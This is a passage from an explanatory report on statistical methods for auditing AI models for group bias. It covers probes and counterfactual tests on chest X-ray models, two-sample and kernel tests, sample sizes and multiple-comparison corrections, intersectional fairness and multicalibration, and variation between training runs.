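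Suppose a network represents each patient with two numbers. The first is the severity of illness plus a group signal, and the second is the severity minus that signal. The signal is 1 for group A and −1 for group B. A patient from A with a severity of 3 gets the numbers 4 and 2, and an equally ill patient from B gets 2 and 4. If the last layer adds the numbers, both patients score 6, so group has no effect on the diagnosis. But a probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 2 for every patient in A and −2 for every patient in B, so it can identify everyone's group.

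In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) applied the same probe to four networks to test how misleading probes can be in practice.

| How the network was trained | AUC of the probe for race |
|---|---|
| To detect disease in patients of all races | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| To detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 to 0.79 |
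| To recognise objects in ordinary photographs | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Not at all (random weights) | 0.67 to 0.75 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it cannot have learned to diagnose people by race. A probe can still predict race from its numbers because they preserve a lot of detail about any image. A successful probe of a diagnostic network is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on race. A failed probe is more informative, because the last layer cannot use information that the numbers do not contain.

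Glocker and colleagues combined three other methods, first testing whether differences between patients could explain the gaps in error rates. The Stanford model's false positive rate for identifying X-rays with nothing wrong was 23% for Black patients and 20% for White patients. When they resampled the test data so that the groups had similar ages and equal rates of disease, both rates became 20%. But the model detected fluid around the lungs in 77% of White patients who had it and only 71% of Black patients who had it, and that six-point gap remained after resampling.

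They also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race at once. It detected disease about as well as the ordinary diagnostic network, though it should have done better if race helped with diagnosis. Race information that the ordinary network had learned by itself does not seem to explain the similar performance, because a probe for race had an AUC about 0.17 lower on that network than on the new one.

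Finally, they examined the directions in which the networks' numbers varied most. In the new network, disease varied mainly along one direction and race along two others at right angles to it, much as the sum and difference do in the example above. In the ordinary network, plots showed no obvious separation by race, but statistical tests found that the scores for fluid were distributed differently for Black patients. Glocker and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence that the models used race but could have missed a weak effect. Their resampling also could not correct for diagnoses that doctors had missed more often in one group. A similar analysis of a foundation model, a large model meant for many tasks, found significant differences between Asian and Black patients in the features related to disease, according to RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex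 Bias* (2023).

Comparisons between models give only indirect evidence. Everyday AI reports that in the X-ray transfer study by Yang and colleagues, the models that predicted demographics best also had the largest fairness gaps. We would expect this if models used race, but a third factor, such as how strongly a model responds to the direction of the beam, could cause both the better predictions and the larger gaps.

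### Changing the group signal

A more direct method is to change the group signal and see whether the decision changes. Karvonen and Marks tested language models that read résumés by moving the models' internal numbers to the midpoint between groups. The gaps in interview rates shrank sharply, which shows, as a probe alone could not, that the models had been using what those numbers encoded.

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, change the image instead. Their generator produces versions of a patient's X-ray that are meant to differ only in race, and a statistical test checks whether a diagnostic model's predictions differ between them. In simulated data, where the researchers knew which models were biased, the method flagged 96% of the biased models but also 22% of the nearly unbiased ones. With real X-rays, it detected bias about as well and raised fewer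 false alarms, around 15%. That result is less convincing because the researchers used the same generator to decide which models were biased.

The method also depends on what the generator changes. If the generator has learned that White patients more often have implanted ports, it may add a port when it makes a patient "White". A diagnostic model that responds to ports would then appear to respond to race. Kasirzadeh and Smart raised the same difficulty about imagining an applicant who differs only in race, and a realistic image does not remove it.

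In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) proposes auditing models with named features by examining explanations of their scores. A standard method calculates how much each feature raised or lowered a person's score. An auditor then trains a classifier to predict people's group from these contributions alone. This can expose a model whose average scores look equal across groups because it favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another.

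This classifier can beat chance even when the model treats the groups the same way, though Ferrara holds that beating chance shows different treatment. The simple hiring model at the start of this report added 0.05 for each year of experience and 0.15 for a certificate. Suppose members of A tend to have three more years of experience and members of B tend to have the certificate. Their scores are equal, and the model applies the same formula to everyone, but the classifier can still predict group membership from the contributions.

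### How to test whether two groups differ

The methods so far assume that an auditor knows where to look. A *two-sample test* asks a more general question, whether two sets of cases come from the same distribution. Suppose an auditor has the website records of 100 people from each group. One such test uses a classifier:

1. Split the people at random into two halves, each with 50 people from each group.
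2. Train a classifier on the first half to predict a person's group from the records.
3. Use it to predict the groups of the people in the second half.
4. Compare the number of correct predictions with what guessing would achieve.

In this example, a simple classifier would get about 68 of the second 100 people right. Guessing would get 59 or more right less than one time in twenty, so the auditor can conclude that the groups differ. Accuracy falls short of 90% because 100 people are too few to establish which group visits each site more often. The auditor needs the separate second half because, with 1,000 features and only 100 people, a classifier can fit the first half perfectly even if the groups do not differ.

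If some people have several records, each person's records must all go into the same half, or the classifier may recognise individuals instead. Repeated records also allow larger differences to arise by chance. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found that the gap in false positive rates expected by chance was typically about twice as large when they allowed for several X-rays per patient as when they treated every X-ray as independent.

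Testing one variable at a time would probably miss the difference. With 100 people from each group, the typical gap of four points on a single site is smaller than the variation due to chance. An auditor who tested all 1,000 sites and corrected for the number of tests would have only about a one in five chance of finding even one significant difference. Sometimes testing variables separately would fail with any amount of data. In the earlier example of applicants with experience or a certificate, each qualification was equally common in both groups, but a classifier that used the combination could predict the group correctly 65% of the time.

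A *kernel test* needs no classifier. The auditor chooses a formula for how similar two people's records are and computes the average similarity of pairs within A, of pairs within B, and of pairs with one person from each. The test statistic is the square of the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that Smola and Smola used:

average within A + average within B − 2 × average across groups

If the three averages are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.38, the result is 0.06. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the group labels and recomputes the result, say 1,000 times. If only eight shuffles give 0.06 or more, chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. This test can use all the data at once, but how well it works depends on the similarity formula. With thousands of features, nearly all pairs look about equally similar when measured by ordinary distances, so a formula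 based on them may miss a difference that a trained classifier would find.

Neither test can prove that two groups are the same. Ma and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell their generated X-rays from real ones. When the generator had left race unchanged, the AUC was about 0.51, which they took as strong evidence that the images contained no artificial traces. But each comparison used only about 500 test images, so the true AUC could easily have been 0.55, and a better classifier might have found traces.

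### What a detected difference means

Reading through individual cases or deleting the protected attribute can't always replace these tests, though people often hope it will. Radiologists who looked through X-rays saw no sign of race, and the images had no race column to delete. Removing the parts of an image that might encode race is also hard. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the area around the lungs. On patients from another hospital, this lowered a probe's AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and left diagnostic accuracy almost unchanged, but it did not lower the probe's AUC on patients from the original hospital.

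A two-sample test would find such signals, but what the result means depends on what the auditor compares. A difference in the X-rays shows only that a model could learn race from them. A difference in the model's errors matters more directly to patients, but still does not identify the cause. Lotfinia and colleagues compared false positive rates between race groups in 117 chest X-ray models. With patients from all hospitals combined, the typical gap between the highest and lowest rates was 21 percentage points. Within single hospitals, it was 12 points in Boston and 6 at Stanford, so part of the overall gap came from which hospitals people had attended.

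The gaps also appeared when the researchers used a network with random weights, so a gap does not prove that a network has learned to recognise race. However, even random weights preserve some racial information that the last layer could use. Within each hospital, the researchers found no significant racial difference in how well the models ranked ill patients above healthy ones, though the tests could have missed moderate differences. This suggests that a hospital might reduce the gaps by adjusting its thresholds, without retraining the model.

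Whether a model should use group membership that people cannot see depends on who is worse off, and a statistically significant result cannot establish that. The race group with the fewest false alarms also tended to be the one in which the models missed the most illness. A patient in that group is less likely to undergo an unnecessary scan but more likely to go home with an undetected disease.

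## Can statistical tests find small biases across many groups?

A statistical test can miss a moderate difference between groups, and the tests Lotfinia and colleagues ran may have missed one. The number of cases an auditor needs depends on how large a gap matters and how many groups are compared, because more comparisons produce more gaps by chance.

### How many people it takes to find a small gap

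Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of group A and 11% of group B. An auditor plans a test at the 5% level, which means that if the two error rates were equal, the test would raise a false alarm in 5% of samples. The test's *power* is the probability that it detects the real gap, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of people needed from each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

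Here p and q are the two error rates, and z₁ and z₂ come from the bell curve. For a 5% level z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84, so

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.0979) / 0.01² ≈ 14,700

An auditor who made 1,000 comparisons at the 5% significance level would get about 50 false alarms from a model that treated every group alike. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.005%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. This raises z₁ to 4.06 and the number of people needed to about 45,000 per group.

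| Error rates to tell apart | People per group, one comparison | People per group, 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 600 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 2,100 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 | 45,000 |

Making a thousand times as many comparisons only triples the number of people needed per group. The size of the gap an auditor wants to detect matters much more, because halving it roughly quadruples the number. The table also counts only the people used to calculate the rate being compared. A true positive rate for a disease is calculated only from patients who have it, so if one patient in ten does, an auditor needs ten times as many patients as the table shows.

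### Too many groups and too few people

Ten yes-or-no attributes divide a population into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full combinations. An auditor may also care about partial combinations, such as women over 60, which leave the other eight attributes open. Each attribute can then be yes, no or open, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, including the full combinations and the whole population. Real attributes often have more than two values. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 full combinations for a European audit with only six attributes, excluding age.

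If 100,000 people were spread evenly over the 1,024 combinations, each would contain about 98. With 100 people per group and an error rate of 10% in one group, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two groups only if the gap is at least about 15 percentage points.

Small samples can make a model's error rates appear to differ between groups when they do not. Suppose a model is wrong about exactly 10% of the people in each of 100 groups, and an auditor samples 100 people from each. The observed error rates will vary with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The highest and lowest rates will typically be about five standard deviations apart, or 15 points. The auditor might find error rates of 18% in one group and 3% in another, even though the true rate is 10% in both.

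The Bonferroni correction would prevent most such mistakes, but it also makes real gaps harder to find. An auditor who wants a list of groups to investigate can usually tolerate a few wrong entries, and can instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged groups that do not have the gap. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It starts with each group's p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large if there were no real gap. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a strict limit, the second with a limit twice as high, and so on. With ten groups and a false discovery rate of 10%, the first five comparisons might look like this.

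| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.05 |

If the remaining five p-values are also above their limits, the procedure flags the first four groups. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would apply a limit of 0.01 to every group and flag only one. Corrections can change an audit's findings considerably. In the study of pymetrics, correction reduced the share of positions found to have adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

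### Fair on each attribute but not on combinations

An auditor could avoid these problems by checking only a few large groups, but this can miss bias against smaller groups within them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that selects only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, the selection rates are as follows.

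| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An audit by race finds no gap, and neither does an audit by sex, although the model rejects every Black woman.

Kearns and colleagues therefore check a large collection of groups, each defined by a simple rule about protected attributes. The collection cannot include every possible group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. For selection rates, a model passes if every group in the collection satisfies

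share of people in the group × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a small limit. For false positive rates, the share counts only members who do not have the outcome.

Himmelreich and colleagues object that this rule protects small groups least. If γ is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even a gap of 100 percentage points, weighted by the group's size, is below γ. The rule can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is correct for 15% of a group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007 and the model passes. If the company collects more data on the group, raising its share to 20%, the weighted gap is 0.14 and the model fails, although it has not become worse.

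Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's disparity by its share of the population because estimates for small groups are unreliable. But the sampling error in a group's rate shrinks only with the square root of the group's size, so this allows larger disparities in small groups than sampling error alone would justify.

### Why the worst group is hard to find

Suppose a model selects half of all applicants, and one group makes up a fifth of the applicants. If the model selects 80% of that group, it selects 42.5% of everyone else. Someone who knew only who belonged to the group could guess that the model selected all its members and rejected everyone else, and would be right 62% of the time. Conversely, if a model selects half of all applicants and a simple rule based on protected attributes predicts its decisions better than chance, the people the rule picks out have an unusual selection rate.

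Finding a mistreated group is therefore equivalent to finding a simple rule that predicts the model's decisions. Computer scientists call this task *weak agnostic learning*. It is weak because the rule only has to do slightly better than chance, and agnostic because nobody assumes that any simple rule predicts the decisions perfectly.

Kearns and colleagues use this equivalence to show that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast algorithm can always find a mistreated group, even when the groups are combinations of yes-or-no attributes. A computer can quickly check the 59,049 groups formed from 10 attributes, but 50 attributes would form about 7 × 10²³. The data needed grows much more slowly than the computation, as the effect of the Bonferroni correction also suggests.

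The result concerns the worst case. Ordinary methods such as logistic regression often predict well on real data, and when they do, an auditor can use them to find mistreated groups. But if the auditor finds none, some may still exist.

Kearns and colleagues also use the equivalence to train fairer models. Two programs take turns:

1. The learner picks the model that makes the fewest errors, counting a penalty for each group that the auditing program has found.
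2. The auditing program looks for the group with the largest weighted gap in false positive rates, averaged over all the learner's models so far.
3. If that gap exceeds γ, the penalty for the group rises, and the learner tries again.

The final system decides each case with a model chosen at random from all the rounds. One version of the algorithm provably reaches a nearly optimal result in a reasonable number of rounds if both programs can solve their own learning problems. The experiments used a faster version with a weaker guarantee.

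They tested the algorithm on data about 1,994 US communities, predicting which ones were in the top 30% for violent crime. The auditing program could define groups by weighted sums of 18 attributes, most of them about race. The algorithm produced a range of trade-offs between error and the weighted gap, from an error rate of 12% with a largest gap of 0.025 to an error rate of 21% with essentially no gap. Always predicting low crime would be wrong 30% of the time. A weighted gap of 0.025 could mean that the low-crime communities in some group make up a quarter of the data and have a false positive rate ten percentage points from the average.

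These results show that the method can work on real data, but the researchers measured error and unfairness on the same communities they used for training. The auditing program was also a simple regression, so it may have missed some unfairly treated groups.

### Multicalibration

Equalising false positive rates runs into infra-marginality with thousands of groups, just as it does with two, because groups differ in how risk is distributed. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and co-authors proposed in 2017, extends calibration to many groups instead. For every group g in a large collection and every score s, it requires

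P(Y = 1 | S = s, person in g) ≈ s

A developer can approach this by correcting scores repeatedly. Suppose only 50% of the women under 25 with a score of 70% have the outcome. The developer lowers their scores to 50%, then looks for another group in which a score doesn't match the outcome rate. Each substantial correction reduces the mean squared error on the training data, which can't fall below zero, so the process eventually stops. As with the method of Kearns and colleagues, finding the next group to correct is a weak learning problem.

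Multicalibration is more attractive than equal error rates if groups differ in risk, because the true probabilities always satisfy it. It can also catch some misconduct that ordinary calibration misses. The bank that scored people only by neighbourhood was calibrated by race, but it would fail multicalibration if the groups tested included ones defined by income and credit history. However, the auditor has to divide each group again by score, so with ten score bands, a group of 1,000 people has an average of only 100 per band.

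### Guarantees for many groups at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a way to bound the gaps in many groups so that all the bounds are likely to be correct together. It uses the *bootstrap*, which simulates how results vary by chance from sample to sample. A computer draws a new sample from the audit records, allowing repeats, and recalculates every group's gap. It then records the largest change in any group, after adjusting for group size. After several hundred repetitions, the 95th percentile of these largest changes gives a margin of error for all the groups at once, which is wider for smaller groups. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, the method accounts for overlaps between groups, such as women and women under 25.

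The bounds were tested on simulated data with 55 overlapping groups, with the goal that all the bounds would be correct at once 90% of the time. Power here means the share of groups for which the bounds could prove that the model's error was within a given limit, counting only groups where it actually was.

| Cases in the audit | How often all the bounds were correct | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 15% |
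| 400 | 85% | 43% |
| 1,600 | 88% | 74% |

The guarantee holds exactly only in very large samples, and here it fell somewhat short. Low statistical power was the larger problem, since an audit of 100 cases could clear only about one in seven of the groups that should have been cleared.

To flag groups with large gaps, Cherian and Candès instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate of fairness. In tests on census data with a 10% target, less than 5% of flags were false on average.

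They then searched about 50 combinations of race, sex and age in the COMPAS data for groups with a false positive rate more than five percentage points above average. The method flagged nearly every group under 25, and among Black defendants it traced the disparity to the younger ones. An audit by race alone would have missed this pattern. The pattern does not prove a double standard, though, because young people reoffend more often.

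The same methods confirmed part of Northpointe's defence. With 90% confidence, the positive predictive value was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. But it was unusually low for women, women under 25 and white women under 25, which fits the earlier finding that COMPAS overstated women's risk.

### Testing against a stated tolerance

Many tests check whether a gap is exactly zero, which it almost never is. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) instead tests whether the gap exceeds a tolerance the auditor set in advance. The method gives each case a weight and calculates how far from equal the weights must be to bring the gap within the tolerance. The further from equal they must be, the stronger the evidence of a violation.

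Tang and colleagues offer one test to formally certify a violation and two more sensitive tests to give early warnings. They simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 people each. They set the tolerance at a quarter of a standard deviation and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target false discovery rate of 5%.

| Test | Audits with a false alarm when no group has a gap | Audits with a false alarm when every gap equals the tolerance | Groups detected when every gap is twice the tolerance |
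|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test | 0% | 3% | 25% |
| Certification test | 0% | 5% | 29% |
| Screening test | 23% | 27% | 32% |
| More sensitive screening test | 30% | 90% | 59% |

The certification test kept false alarms near the target but missed most violations in groups this small. The most sensitive test found twice as many violations, but it raised at least one false alarm in almost every audit where all groups were exactly at the tolerance. Tang and colleagues present the screening tests as exploratory and do not claim that they control false alarms. The design of these tests is also questionable, because one component compares two random halves of the same group and can trigger an alarm unrelated to how the model treats that group.

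Whether a test finds a violation can depend on the tolerance chosen. In the COMPAS data, Tang and colleagues found with 90% confidence that the positive predictive value was at least 2.51 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. This shows a violation if the tolerance is one point, but not if it is three. They call their bound stronger than the 1.87 points that Cherian and Candès reported, but they used 2,174 defendants and the earlier analysis used 2,525, so the difference may not come from the method.

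### Adapting the search to the data

Ferrara proposes using different tests for groups of different sizes. For large groups, a *Wald test* divides the gap by its standard error and compares the result with the bell curve. This test works badly when there are only a few cases, so small groups get a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible rates and narrows it as evidence accumulates. The auditor also calculates the smallest gap that could be detected in each group with the available data. Ferrara calls the range of gaps too small to detect a "no-power zone". By the formula at the start of this section, with a 10% error rate in one group, that zone extends to about four percentage points for groups of 1,000 and 1.2 for groups of 10,000. Including these figures in a report prevents readers from concluding that there is no bias when there was too little data to detect it.

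Another approach finds the groups from the data. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method that test makers use to check whether questions work the same way for different people. To check a model for bias by age, for example, a program sorts the cases by age and keeps a running total of how far each of the model's errors is above or below the average error. If errors are unrelated to age, the total stays near zero. If the model scores young people too high and older people too low, the total rises and then falls. When the peak is too high to be chance, the program splits the cases there and repeats the search within each part. The method doesn't need age bands chosen in advance. A second test looks for groups whose errors vary more widely.

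Debelak simulated an essay-marking model and gave the program five facts about each writer, only one of which was related to the errors. The simulated gap was 0.2 marks on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Essays | False alarms when there was no gap | Power when there was a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 11% |
| 200 | 3% | 43% |
| 500 | 3% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 100% |

The two groups in these simulations were the same size. When the groups were unequal, with 500 essays in total and a slightly larger gap of 0.25, power was 91% if the smaller group had written 100 of the essays but only 32% if it had written 50. The program could also identify the wrong attribute as the cause. When the model marked one topic too harshly and boys chose that topic more often than girls, the program always found a problem but identified the right cause only 66% of the time.

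A tree search that looks at one attribute at a time can also miss the kind of unfairness that worried Kearns and colleagues. In the example of the model that selects only Black men and white women, neither race nor sex shows a gap by itself, so the program would have no basis for its first split.

Auditors who can submit cases to a model may also need fewer of them if they choose carefully. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, describe a program that learns how a model's decisions differ between groups and then submits the cases that would add the most information. With random sampling, halving the margin of error takes about four times as many cases. Ajarra and Basu prove that their method needs at most about twice as many if the model belongs to a known family with limited complexity. A modified version still works if the company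 falsifies its answers less than half the time to hide a gap. But the method compares only selection rates. Comparing error rates also requires data on what happened to people, which the model cannot supply.

### When a test finds nothing

Suppose a model's true error rates are 10% in one group and 15% in another, and an auditor samples 100 people from each. A test at the 5% level will miss the gap about four times in five. Yet in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever their test finds no significant gap. The test's 95% confidence regions were accurate in simulations, containing the true gaps 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for a bootstrap method. But a company could get the certificate more easily by supplying less data, because the test misses more gaps in smaller samples.

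Himmelreich and colleagues treat the problem as a question of who bears the burden of proof. An "optimist" auditor presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, while a "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair until the data show that it is fair. They also ask whether the model works well enough for every group, rather than equally well. Suppose the model must be right at least 70% of the time in each group, and both auditors use a margin of error of 1.64 standard errors.

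| Observed accuracy | People in the group | Plausible range | Optimist's verdict | Pessimist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 50 | 51% to 73% | Fair | Not shown to be fair |
| 75% | 50 | 65% to 85% | Fair | Not shown to be fair |
| 62% | 1,000 | 59% to 65% | Unfair | Not shown to be fair |
| 75% | 1,000 | 73% to 77% | Fair | Fair |

The pessimist's rule is better for certifying a model because it gives the company a reason to collect more data. But with thousands of small groups, almost no model could pass. The simple formula for the margin is also unreliable in tiny groups. If the model is right about all three people in a group, the formula gives a margin of zero and the group passes.

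An auditor who wants to show that two groups are treated equally can test whether the gap between their error rates is smaller than a chosen tolerance. If both error rates are really 10%, showing that they differ by less than one percentage point with 80% power takes about 15,400 people per group, slightly more than detecting a one-point gap would take.

### When a test finds a tiny gap

With millions of cases, almost any gap is statistically significant. If an auditor has five million people in each group and observes error rates of 10.00% and 10.05%, the p-value is about 0.008. The second group has one extra mistake for every 2,000 people, or 2,500 in total. Many would consider that trivial for film recommendations, but the harm is considerable if each mistake is a wrongly refused medical treatment.

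A tolerance, the largest gap considered acceptable, separates the question of whether a gap matters from the statistical question of whether it exists. The auditor can report that the gap is real, that it is well below one point, and how many people it affects. Someone still has to justify the tolerance and, as the draft European standard requires, set it before testing.

### When retraining moves the gap

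An audit examines one trained model, but developers often retrain models. Training usually involves chance, since the program starts from random weights and processes examples in random order. A number called the *random seed* determines both. Two runs with different seeds can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes.

In small groups, a few changed decisions can create or remove a gap. Suppose two models disagree about 5% of people. In a group of 40 people who do not have the outcome, they would disagree about two. If both decisions change in the same direction, switching models moves the false positive rate by five percentage points. In larger groups, changes in opposite directions are more likely to cancel out.

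More test data for one model cannot show how much the gap varies between training runs. Suppose the true gap averages three points across runs, with a standard deviation of one point. A very large test might measure one model's gap as 3.0 points, give or take 0.1, but the next model trained the same way could easily have a gap of two or four. To make a claim about the training method, a developer has to train several models and report how much their gaps vary.

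The developer can also use this variation to find a fairer model. If the developer trained 20 such models, the fairest would typically have a gap of about 1.1 points, perhaps with no loss of accuracy. That would benefit the people the model affects. But some of the apparent improvement may come from luck in the test sample, so the developer should measure the chosen model's gap again on people whose data was not used to choose it.
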